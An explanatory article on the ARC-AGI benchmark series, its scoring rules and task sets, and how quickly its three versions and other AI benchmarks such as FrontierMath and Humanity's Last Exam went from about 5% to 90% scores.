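# ARC-AGI and the speed at which AI benchmarks saturate after the first gains

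## What ARC-AGI tests and what it means for a benchmark to be saturated

ARC-AGI is a series of artificial intelligence (AI) tests made up of puzzles that people can solve without training. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could learn whatever a person can. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, added a second version in March 2025 and a third in March 2026. AI models at first scored close to zero on each version, but their scores rose quickly after the first real gains. Scores on other AI tests have followed the same pattern. A low score therefore shows what models cannot do today, but it may be a poor guide to what they will be able to do next year.

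A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known correct outcomes that researchers use to compare different systems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of the progress in AI because they are easy to repeat and the same for everyone. He also warns that a team working towards a single score tends to take shortcuts on everything the score doesn't measure.

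### A grid puzzle and the idea behind it

In one of Chollet's examples, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. Each input grid contains a red object and a blue object some distance apart. In the matching output grid, the red object has moved towards the blue one until they touch. The solver must infer this rule from the pairs and produce the output for a new input grid.

Tasks in the 2019 set have an average of 3.3 example pairs, ten possible colours, and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver must choose the height and width of the output grid and the colour of every cell. Chollet allowed three tries per test grid, told the solver only whether each try was right or wrong, and gave no partial credit. A grid of the median height and width has ninety cells, so a solver that places an object one cell short of its correct position gets most cells right but earns no credit. The score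 is the percentage of tasks solved.

The puzzles require very little knowledge. A solver needs to count to about ten, recognise simple geometry such as symmetry or the inside of a shape, and understand that objects hold together and can touch. Chollet left out language and facts about the world so that a system would gain no advantage from being trained on more text than others.

This design rests on Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, on tasks that neither the system nor its developers could prepare for. Chollet argues that with unlimited prior knowledge or training data, developers can give a system any level of skill, so skill alone is not evidence of intelligence. Someone who plays chess well had to learn it with a general ability that would have served for other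 things too, whereas a chess program's developers may have written the skill in or supplied as much practice material as it took. *PotARCin* (2026) explains that the example pairs of an ARC puzzle are the experience and the rule is the skill, so the learning happens within a single task.

Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a worry more damaging to the test, that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at those puzzles. Chollet had acknowledged a similar risk, calling his claims highly speculative and singling out unforeseen shortcuts as a danger to them.

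He also wanted a test that nobody could practise for, so he advised against tasks that a developer can generate at will. Such practice has become hard to prevent. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and they call all later training post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a reward. Because a program can check the answer to a grid puzzle, developers can use large numbers of these puzzles for reinforcement learning.

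### The second and third versions

The weaknesses of the first version were clear by 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in the 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden tasks, while all of that year's entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through candidate programs. Nearly half the tasks may therefore have rewarded computing power more than reasoning. The organisers had also used the same hundred hidden tasks in every major competition from 2020 to 2024 and had reported an estimated 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the tasks. The test was also too easy for able people, who solved over 97% of it.

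ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of the first version but makes the puzzles more complex. Most tasks in the first version require a single transformation. A task in ARC-AGI-2 may require the solver to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and place each in the hole that fits it. Other tasks need a chain of steps in which each depends on the last, or contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the examples. People take an average of 2.7 minutes per task according to Chollet and colleagues, but about five minutes according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which gives a figure of 30 seconds for the first version.

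ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example pairs with small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player learns which moves are available: at most five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described the games as having no instructions, no rules and no stated goals. The player has to work out by experimenting what the moves do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge in levels that combine the same mechanics in harder ways. The first level serves as a tutorial, and random play sometimes completes it.

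The foundation had two reasons for the change. Grid puzzles test whether a system can infer a rule from data it is given, and the foundation wanted to test whether a system can also gather the data itself, settle on a goal and plan towards it. It had also come to believe that leading models had trained, intentionally or not, on so many ARC-like puzzles that the hidden tasks in the first two versions were no longer unfamiliar to them. For the third version, it deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones.

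### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

Finishing a level is not enough for full marks. The foundation compares the number of moves an AI system makes with the number a person needed on first meeting the game, a measure it calls relative human action efficiency. Only moves that act on the game count; the model may reason for as long as it likes in between. In the rules at launch, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* sets them out, the score for level $l$ was

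$$S_l = \min\left(1, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

where $h_l$ is the human number of moves and $a_l$ the AI's. If the person needed 10 moves, an AI that also takes 10 earns 100%, one that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. Squaring the ratio makes aimless exploration expensive, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, although the human count includes exploration too.

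The score for each game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. If a model matches the human count on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many moves as the human on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. The benchmark score is the mean over all games. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, because finishing after that would earn a level score of at most 4%.

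The foundation soon revised these rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April 2026, and the paper's 20 April revision includes it. At launch, $h_l$ was the move count of the second-best human player. It is now the upper median among the people who finished the level, which means third place out of four or five finishers. The cap on each level's score rose from 1 to 1.15, so a very efficient level can make up for a weak one. A new cap limits each game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. The foundation explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that a single lucky human run had set the standard on some levels, and that one poor level could spoil an otherwise excellent game's score. It puts the net effect of the changes at half a percentage point.

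The published rules are unclear about the maximum score for a level. *ARC-AGI-3* gives it as 115% in the text, but its equation caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. The difference only matters near the top of the scale. A model that earns the maximum on the first four of five levels could use about 20% more moves than the human baseline on the last level and still score 100% under the text, or nearly 70% more under the equation. On either reading, a perfect score no longer requires human efficiency on every level, though ARC Prize describes it that way.

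Scores on the third version of ARC-AGI are not comparable with those on the first two. A model that finished every level of every game but took twice as many moves as a human would score 25%.

### Who is scored on which tasks

Each version has public tasks, which anyone may download and train on, and hidden ones. The hidden tasks fall into two sets because commercial models run on their owners' computers. To test such a model, ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the model's provider, which could in principle see them, so it uses a separate set for these tests, called the semi-private set. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain the data, but it acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time.

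The foundation shares the fully private set with almost nobody and uses it to rank entries in its prize competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Entries run without internet access, which ARC Prize noted in its 2025 rules excludes systems that depend on commercial models such as GPT or Claude. They also have far less computing power. A competition score and a commercial model's score therefore come from different tasks under different limits, even when the benchmark version is the same.

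ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public tasks and two hidden sets of 100. ARC-AGI-2 has hidden sets of 120 each. ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games, with 55 in each hidden set. Outside researchers generally cannot obtain the hidden games, so papers such as *Schema* (2026) report results on the public 25, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps those results off its official leaderboard. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private hidden set. Until the foundation resolves this contradiction, nobody can safely infer a hidden-set score from a public one.

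### Feasible, stagnant, saturated

A benchmark's frontier score is the best verified score at a given date. For ARC-AGI, ARC Prize recognises a score as verified only if it comes from the hidden tasks through its own official process. We call a benchmark feasible once its frontier score reaches about 5%, so that models solve some tasks repeatably. We measure how fast it saturates by its crossing time, which is how long the frontier score takes to rise from 5% to 90%.

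The lower mark has some support in practice, since Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise and find a consistent signal only above that level. On a set of 120 tasks, 5% is six tasks. The upper mark is more arbitrary. It leaves a little room for faulty or ambiguous tasks, but the foundation's own grand prize for ARC-AGI-2 requires 85%. Both marks are conventions chosen for comparison, and other choices would lengthen or shorten every crossing time.

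*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer rank the leading models because their scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but far below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant, and a new kind of model may make it useful again. ARC-AGI-2 appeared stagnant in May 2025, when seven systems that had scored between 17% and 56% on the first version all scored between 0.9% and 3.0% on the second. The date when a model first scores 90% is a convenient marker of saturation but an imperfect one, since that model may be well ahead of its rivals.

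People often consider a benchmark saturated once models reach human-level performance. Akhtar and colleagues reject this, because models may still differ measurably after passing the human score. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model passed the nominal human baseline on ARC-AGI-1 with 76% or 88%, depending on how much computing it used. A later released version scored 53%, so the test could still distinguish between the two. On ARC-AGI-2, the human level depends on how one counts. Test-takers solved 66% of the test pairs they attempted, but the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* treats the baseline as passed with GPT-5.2 at 52.9%. Both figures leave at least a third of the scale above them.

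ARC-AGI-3 is a special case because its maximum score is set at human efficiency. The baseline for each level counts only people who finished it, so it does not represent the average person. When ARC Prize says that people score 100%, it means that at least two people finished each game. In its table for the public games, 145 of 342 plays, about 42%, ended in a complete solution. A model that matches the baseline on every level gets the maximum score, and further improvement cannot raise it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The model scored 99.9% with one harness, the software that decides what a model sees and remembers during a test, and 62.7% with another.

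## How scores rose on the three versions of ARC-AGI

The frontier score on ARC-AGI-1 took between four and a half and six years to climb from 5% to 90%. On ARC-AGI-2 the same climb took between 8 and 14 months. On ARC-AGI-3 the best score went from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks. The two later versions fit the idea that AI benchmarks saturate quickly after the first gains, but ARC-AGI-1 does not, because after a program solved 20% of its hidden tasks in 2020, the score barely moved for almost four years.

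### ARC-AGI-1

| Date | Score | System | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20% | Winning contest entry, program search | Fully private |
| Early 2024 | about 34% | Best system before the 2024 contest | Fully private |
| 19 July 2024 | over 40% | MindsAI, contest entry | Fully private |
| End of the 2024 contest | 55.5% | MindsAI, unpublished method | Fully private |
| End of the 2024 contest | 53.5% | ARChitects, best open-source entry | Fully private |
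| December 2024 | 76% and 88% | OpenAI's o3-preview with less and more computing | Semi-private |
| 9 June 2026 | 98.5% | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Semi-private |

The winner in 2020 used program synthesis, which assembles candidate programs from simple grid operations and keeps the ones that reproduce the example pairs. Chollet and colleagues point out that over the next four years, AI companies scaled up their language models by a factor of more than 10,000, while the best ARC-AGI-1 score rose by about 14 points, or three or four points a year. The improvements in larger models helped very little with grid puzzles.

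The slow period ended with the 2024 contest. ARC Prize announced a record of 39% on 21 June and a score above 40% four weeks later. The MindsAI team finished at 55.5% but did not publish its method, so the ARChitects won first prize with 53.5%. They used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a task's examples before the model tries to solve that task.

OpenAI's o3-preview followed in December. It was a reasoning model, a language model that has learned to work through a problem at length before it answers. It scored 88%, which was 54 points above the best score at the start of the year and almost four times the gain of the previous four years. Some of that increase reflects the change from contest conditions to the conditions for commercial models. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53%, about the same as the contest winners.

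The rise from 5% to 90% began in 2020 at the latest, because that year's score of 20% was already well above 5%. It ended between December 2024, when o3-preview scored 88%, and June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5%. If the upper mark were 85%, o3-preview would have completed the rise after about four and a half years.

ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten releases by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between June and November 2026, all at 98.5%. According to ARC Prize, two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, so the test also has almost no room to measure performance above that of able humans.

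### ARC-AGI-2

| Date | Score | System | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | OpenAI's o3, reasoning model | Semi-private |
| 3 November 2025 | 24.0% | NVARC, contest entry | Fully private |
| December 2025 | 37.6% | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning model | Semi-private |
| December 2025 | 54% | Poetiq's refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, reasoning model | Semi-private |
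| 9 June 2026 | 89.2% | Claude Fable 5, reasoning model | Semi-private |
| 9 July 2026 | 92.5% | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, reasoning model | Semi-private |
| 17 November 2026 | 95.8% | OpenAI's GPT-6.2, reasoning model | Semi-private |

When the second version came out in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for language models without extended reasoning and single digits for the reasoning models then available. eWeek reported 0.0% for Claude 3.7, 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best score in May was 3.0%, still in the range that Chollet and colleagues regard as noise.

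The frontier score passed 5% sometime between that May and 3 November 2025, when the year's contest closed with a top score of 24%. It passed 90% with GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. The rise from 5% to 90% therefore took between 8 and 14 months.

Most of the climb happened in the middle of that period. In December 2025 the best verified result was 54%, from a refinement loop, a procedure that repeatedly proposes an answer, checks it against the given examples and revises it. About two months later Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, and the next 11 points took nine months.

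The curve flattens near the top, so the exact crossing time depends on very few tasks. Claude Fable 5's 89.2% in June is 107 of the 120 tasks, and one more would have ended the crossing a month earlier. With an upper mark of 80%, it would have ended in February. Between July and November the frontier score rose by only four tasks, from 111 to 115, and the sampling error on a set of this size is about two percentage points. ARC-AGI-2 is now saturated too, with the top models, from three companies, all scoring between 90% and 96%.

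### ARC-AGI-3

All the scores in this table come from commercial reasoning models on the 55 semi-private games.

| Date | Score | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.50% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Figure from the paper's April revision |
| Spring 2026 | 0.43% | GPT-5.5 | Official harness |
| About 1 June 2026 | 1.5% | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official harness |
| 9 July 2026 | 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness |
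| 24 July 2026 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | Official harness, High reasoning effort only |
| 2 September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort |

At launch the four leading models were practically tied. The Decoder listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%, GPT-5.4 at 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25% and Grok 4.20 at zero. The score depends on the number of moves and gives more weight to later levels. If every game had five levels, a model that finished only the first level as efficiently as a person would earn a fifteenth of that game's score. GPT-5.5's 0.43% would then be equivalent to finishing three or four first levels that efficiently across all 55 games.

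The models understood parts of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that identified what a single move did but failed to work out the rule behind it, or that mistook the game for a familiar one. Others finished a level but could not apply what had worked there to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, less than the older Opus 4.6, which suggests that differences between scores this low mean very little.

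GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 models, was the first model with a verified score above 5%. It scored 7.8%, equivalent to a little over four complete games. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes this as 20 times better than GPT-5.5, but the ratio is closer to 18, and either figure depends on GPT-5.5's near-zero score. Fifteen days later, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, equivalent to 17 games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it also finished five public games that no model had finished before, raising the total from one to six of the 25.

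The crossing may have started about a month earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* quotes ARC Prize as putting Anthropic's Fable-class models at around 20%. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, before GPT-5.6, but ARC Prize's results table gives no ARC-AGI-3 score for it.

#### Whether the series is continuous

A change in the harness could make scores jump without any change in the models. ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses in September, so it matters which one matches the official July harness.

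The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model selects. These descriptions are compatible, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness. The July and September scores therefore belong to the same series.

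Two earlier changes make the scores harder to compare. ARC Prize changed the scoring rules in April, and around 1 June it reworded its default instructions to explicitly invite models to leave notes for later moves. It announced the new wording in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reported Opus 4.8's score of 1.5%. Some of the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 may come from the new wording. The wording cannot explain the later rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, although reasoning effort probably explains a small part of it. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at the High setting. It reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% at its own High setting, though the two companies may not mean the same thing by "High".

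#### When the crossing ended

On the Standard harness, the frontier score rose by 55 points in 55 days to 62.7%, still far from 90%. With the other harness, which preserves a model's reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. Counting from GPT-5.6's 7.8% to that 99.9% gives a crossing time of eight weeks, but the two scores were measured under different conditions.

A consistent count would be longer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% in a run that preserved its reasoning. Because it already scored 38% under the more generous conditions in July, the crossing from 5% under those conditions must have begun earlier. The benchmark came out in March, so the crossing took at most a little over five months.

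Later scores do not settle the date on the Standard harness, because ARC Prize lists them without naming a harness. They are 96.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The same list gives 99.95% for GPT-6, which can only come from the more generous harness, so the newer figures should not be added to the series that ends at 62.7%.

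Other companies' models on the same list are far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash rose from 3.3% in September to 5.8% in October. xAI's Grok models scored 0.3% in mid-July, 2.1% in August and 10.1% in late September, a rise similar to that of OpenAI's models a few months earlier. Although there is some uncertainty about the harness, the rise seems unlikely to have depended on a trick known to only one company.

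By September, ARC Prize had not settled on a successor but was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve AI systems). *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) already uses the name ARC-AGI-4 for a test of open-ended innovation and sketches how Case and Danger's program might approach one.

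### What contest entrants achieved with less computing

Contest scores on ARC-AGI-2 are much lower than commercial ones. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. NVARC won with 24.0%, the ARChitects came second with 16.5% and MindsAI came third with 12.6%. The fifth-place team scored 6.5%, so the benchmark was still barely feasible for nearly every team.

Differences in spending explain a good part of the gap. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the contest's computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or 42 cents per task, and NVARC, the contest winner, used about 20 cents. ARC Prize (2025) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 31% for 81 cents per task, Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 and Poetiq's refinement of Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for about $30. Across this range, scores rise by an average of roughly four points with each doubling of the cost. The four systems also differ in much besides cost,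 and NVARC faced different hidden tasks, so the pattern may be partly luck. Still, NVARC's score at the end of 2025 was about what one would expect from its budget.

The gap between commercial and contest scores then widened. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored above 90%, at a cost per task that Alberto describes as negligible. Case and Danger, whose 2026 contest entry is one of those with a public score, reached 31.5% on the contest leaderboard by combining NVARC's system with their own program, which searches for short rules and contains no neural network. Their program takes 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. By itself it scored 13.3% on the public tasks, slightly above the score of the third-placed 2025 entry on the private tasks. The combined system gained seven or eight points for almost no money, in a period when commercial models gained more than fifty.

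ARC Prize 2026 also includes a contest on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize (2026) announced the winners of a first interim prize, for work up to 30 June, but did not give their scores. The leading entry, from Tufa Labs, runs a freely available language model of 27 billion parameters on the contest's own hardware and lets it write small programs as it plays. Tufa Labs reported that handmade tools had hurt the model's performance, and that the gains came from better base models and from giving the model images of the game. The third-placed team built a system to generate and compare several candidate moves, but got its best score with all of it switched off. If this pattern holds across the contest, entrants now depend on the same improvements in language models as everyone else, though they lag some distance behind and have smaller budgets.

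### Why the gains of 2020 led nowhere for four years

| Version | First frontier score of 5% | First frontier score of 90% | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 at the latest | December 2024 to June 2026 | 4½ to 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May to November 2025 | 9 July 2026 | 8 to 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved | March to July 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 8 weeks to 5 months |
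| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 9 July 2026 | Not dated; 62.7% on 2 September 2026 | Open |

If a benchmark counts as feasible once AI scores 5% on it, ARC-AGI-1 was feasible in 2020. A prediction made then that it would saturate within a year or two would have been badly wrong, so the rule needs a condition or must be dropped.

One possible condition for fast saturation is that the first gains come from a method that is still improving. Program search was not such a method, because the number of candidate programs multiplies with every step a task requires. With a hundred basic operations, there are 10,000 programs of two steps and 100 million of four, so a computer a hundred times faster can search programs only one step longer. The 2020 winner had already solved the tasks with short solutions. Better engineering could solve a few more, but all of that year's entries combined solved only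 49% of the tasks. Reasoning models had no such obvious limit. Their developers were releasing a stronger one every few months, and each could be tried on the puzzles immediately.

A second explanation is that ARC-AGI-1 seems to contain easy tasks that a system can solve without the ability the rest require. CompressARC, a prize-winning entry from 2025, is a neural network with just 76,000 parameters that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solves 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, the same share as the 2020 winner solved on the private tasks, but only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. A score of 20% on ARC-AGI-1 was therefore weak evidence that a system would go on to solve the other 80%. A score of 5% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize designed to be hard for reasoning models in particular, was considerably stronger evidence.

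Scores may also have risen slowly because too few people were trying to raise them. The ARC Prize Foundation and its larger prizes date from 2024, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all reporting ARC-AGI scores with their new models. During the slow years, the benchmark received little money or attention. This cannot be the whole explanation, because language models improved greatly at other things in those years while the ARC-AGI-1 score barely rose. But nobody knows how much sooner it would have risen if the large companies had cared about it in 2021.

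The three explanations are compatible, and one slow case is not enough to decide between them. The two fast cases are also closer to a single period of progress measured by two tests than to two independent confirmations of a general law. Successive reasoning models from the same few companies accounted for most of the rise in the frontier score on ARC-AGI-2 and all of it on ARC-AGI-3. On the same day, GPT-5.6 completed the crossing on ARC-AGI-2 and began the verified crossing on ARC-AGI-3.

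In these cases, an observer could have told at the time whether the method was improving. The condition about an improving method would be circular if the only way to recognise one were to wait for scores to rise. The 2020 winner was a program written for one contest, and no stronger successor was in development. When GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, its makers were already working on the next model, and the previous year's models had just raised scores on ARC-AGI-2 from 3% to above 80% in nine months. A first score of 5% or 10% was therefore a reason to expect rapid saturation in the case of GPT-5.6 but not in 2020.

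## How quickly other benchmarks have saturated

Like ARC-AGI-2, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, saturated in about a year, with scores rising from 5% to 90% in 11 to 14 months. Scores on other well-known tests have risen more slowly. On SWE-bench, a programming test, models were still below 90% at the end of 2025, more than twenty months after they first passed 5%. Twenty months after the launch of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge, the best score was about 61%. In a study of 60 benchmarks, nearly half were rated highly saturated, but that count depends heavily on how the study measures saturation.

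### Four tests and their dates

| Benchmark | Early score | Later scores | Crossing time | Change in the task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 88%, June 2026; 97.6%, September 2026 | 11 to 14 months | Faulty problems corrected in 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3%, January 2025 | 48.4%, February 2026; 61.4%, September 2026 (text only) | Open after 20 months | From 3,000 questions to 2,500 |
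| SWE-bench | 2%, October 2023 | 80.9%, November 2025 | Over 20 months | From 2,294 tasks to 500 checked ones |
| MATH | 6.9%, March 2021 | 99.2%, April 2025 | At most about 4 years | Later scores use a selection of 500 problems |

#### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. The benchmark's first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, or two or three problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, or six of 48 problems. The model also solved six in another run, and the two runs together solved eight different problems. All models tested up to then had solved only nine between them.

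At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, which amounts to missing one problem. Later that month, Astra solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI model, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

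In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The June and September scores come from the corrected set, and the earlier scores come from the original. If a third of the original Tier 4 problems had errors that would make even a perfect model lose the point, the highest possible score was about 67%. GPT-5 Pro's 13% would then correspond to almost 20% on the corrected set, and the first score of 5% to 7% or 8%. The correction therefore made the curve steeper, but even after adjusting for it, scores rose by nearly 80 points in about a year.

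Correcting a single problem can also change a model's score, since each is worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organisation fixed a faulty grader for one problem and a faulty statement in another, then adjusted the affected scores.

OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, which could have given its models an advantage. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved three of those 28 problems and five of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. These results show no sign of an advantage, but GPT-5 Pro solved too few problems to rule one out.

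#### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI launched Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Its questions cover more than 100 subjects and have short or multiple-choice answers that a program can mark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) says a new test was needed because models already scored over 90% on popular exams such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge.

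Sources differ on the top starting score on Humanity's Last Exam. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives 8.3% for OpenAI's o1, the best model in the launch tests. The newsletter Understanding AI gives 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which could not read images, so its score covers only the text questions. These make up 87% of the exam, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*. By either figure, the top score was above 5% from the start.

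In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38.3% on Humanity's Last Exam and GPT-5.2 scored 29.9%, according to *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제* (전, 2026). Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by 12 February, and by September the best score on the text questions was 61.4%. The top score thus rose by about three points a month in the exam's first year and about two points a month after that, although the September score excludes questions with images. The question set also shrank. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes 3,000 questions, the text-only page 2,700, and the final paper 2,500.

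Scores on the exam may never reach 90%, however good the models become. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the exam, so errors at that rate would lower a perfect model's score by about five points, and any errors in other subjects would lower it further. Human experts score only around 90% in their own fields.

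Testers have begun to use a replacement, HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions that the exam's makers published in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on it. The increase from 61.4% reflects both a newer model and a different set of questions, so it does not show how far the original score would have risen.

#### SWE-bench and MATH

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the model's fix. In October 2023 the best model solved 2% of the 2,294 tasks, and by the following spring a system using GPT-4 solved about 12%. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that programmers had checked. GPT-4o had scored 16% on the full set and scored 33% on the subset, so the change of tasks alone roughly doubled its score.

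OpenAI's o3-preview reached 72% on the subset in December 2024, but the next nine points took eleven months, until Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Faulty tasks explain part of this slowdown. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models most often fail have tests that reject working solutions.

MATH, a collection of competition math problems, is the oldest of the four tests. GPT-2 scored 6.9% in the original March 2021 paper. Akhtar and colleagues list o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, at 99.2%. Other models may have passed 90% before o3, so scores took at most about four years to rise from 6.9% to above 90%.

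Crossing times are meaningful only for benchmarks on which random guessing scores close to zero. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so random guessing scores 25% and there is no first score of 5% to measure from. GPT-4 scored 38.8% when the test appeared in November 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 87.7% in July 2025. On a scale where 25% becomes zero and 100% stays the same, scores rose from 18% to 84% in twenty months.

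Three of the seven tests, counting each version of ARC-AGI separately, went from 5% to 90% in 14 months or less: ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath Tier 4, and ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved the model's reasoning. All three came out in 2025 or 2026. ARC-AGI-1, MATH and SWE-bench were in use before reasoning models existed, so their age, rather than their content, may explain much of the difference in speed. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't fit this explanation, since it is as recent as the fast ones. Better reasoning may help less on that test because many of its questions require rare facts, such as the anatomy of a hummingbird's tail, but one case is not enough to tell.

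### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues looked for more general evidence by collecting 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, then adding others from widely cited papers and targeted searches. They removed tests with images, unclear rules or outdated leaderboards, which left 60.

Their index compares the best model on a benchmark with the fifth best. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores, written as fractions, then

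$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

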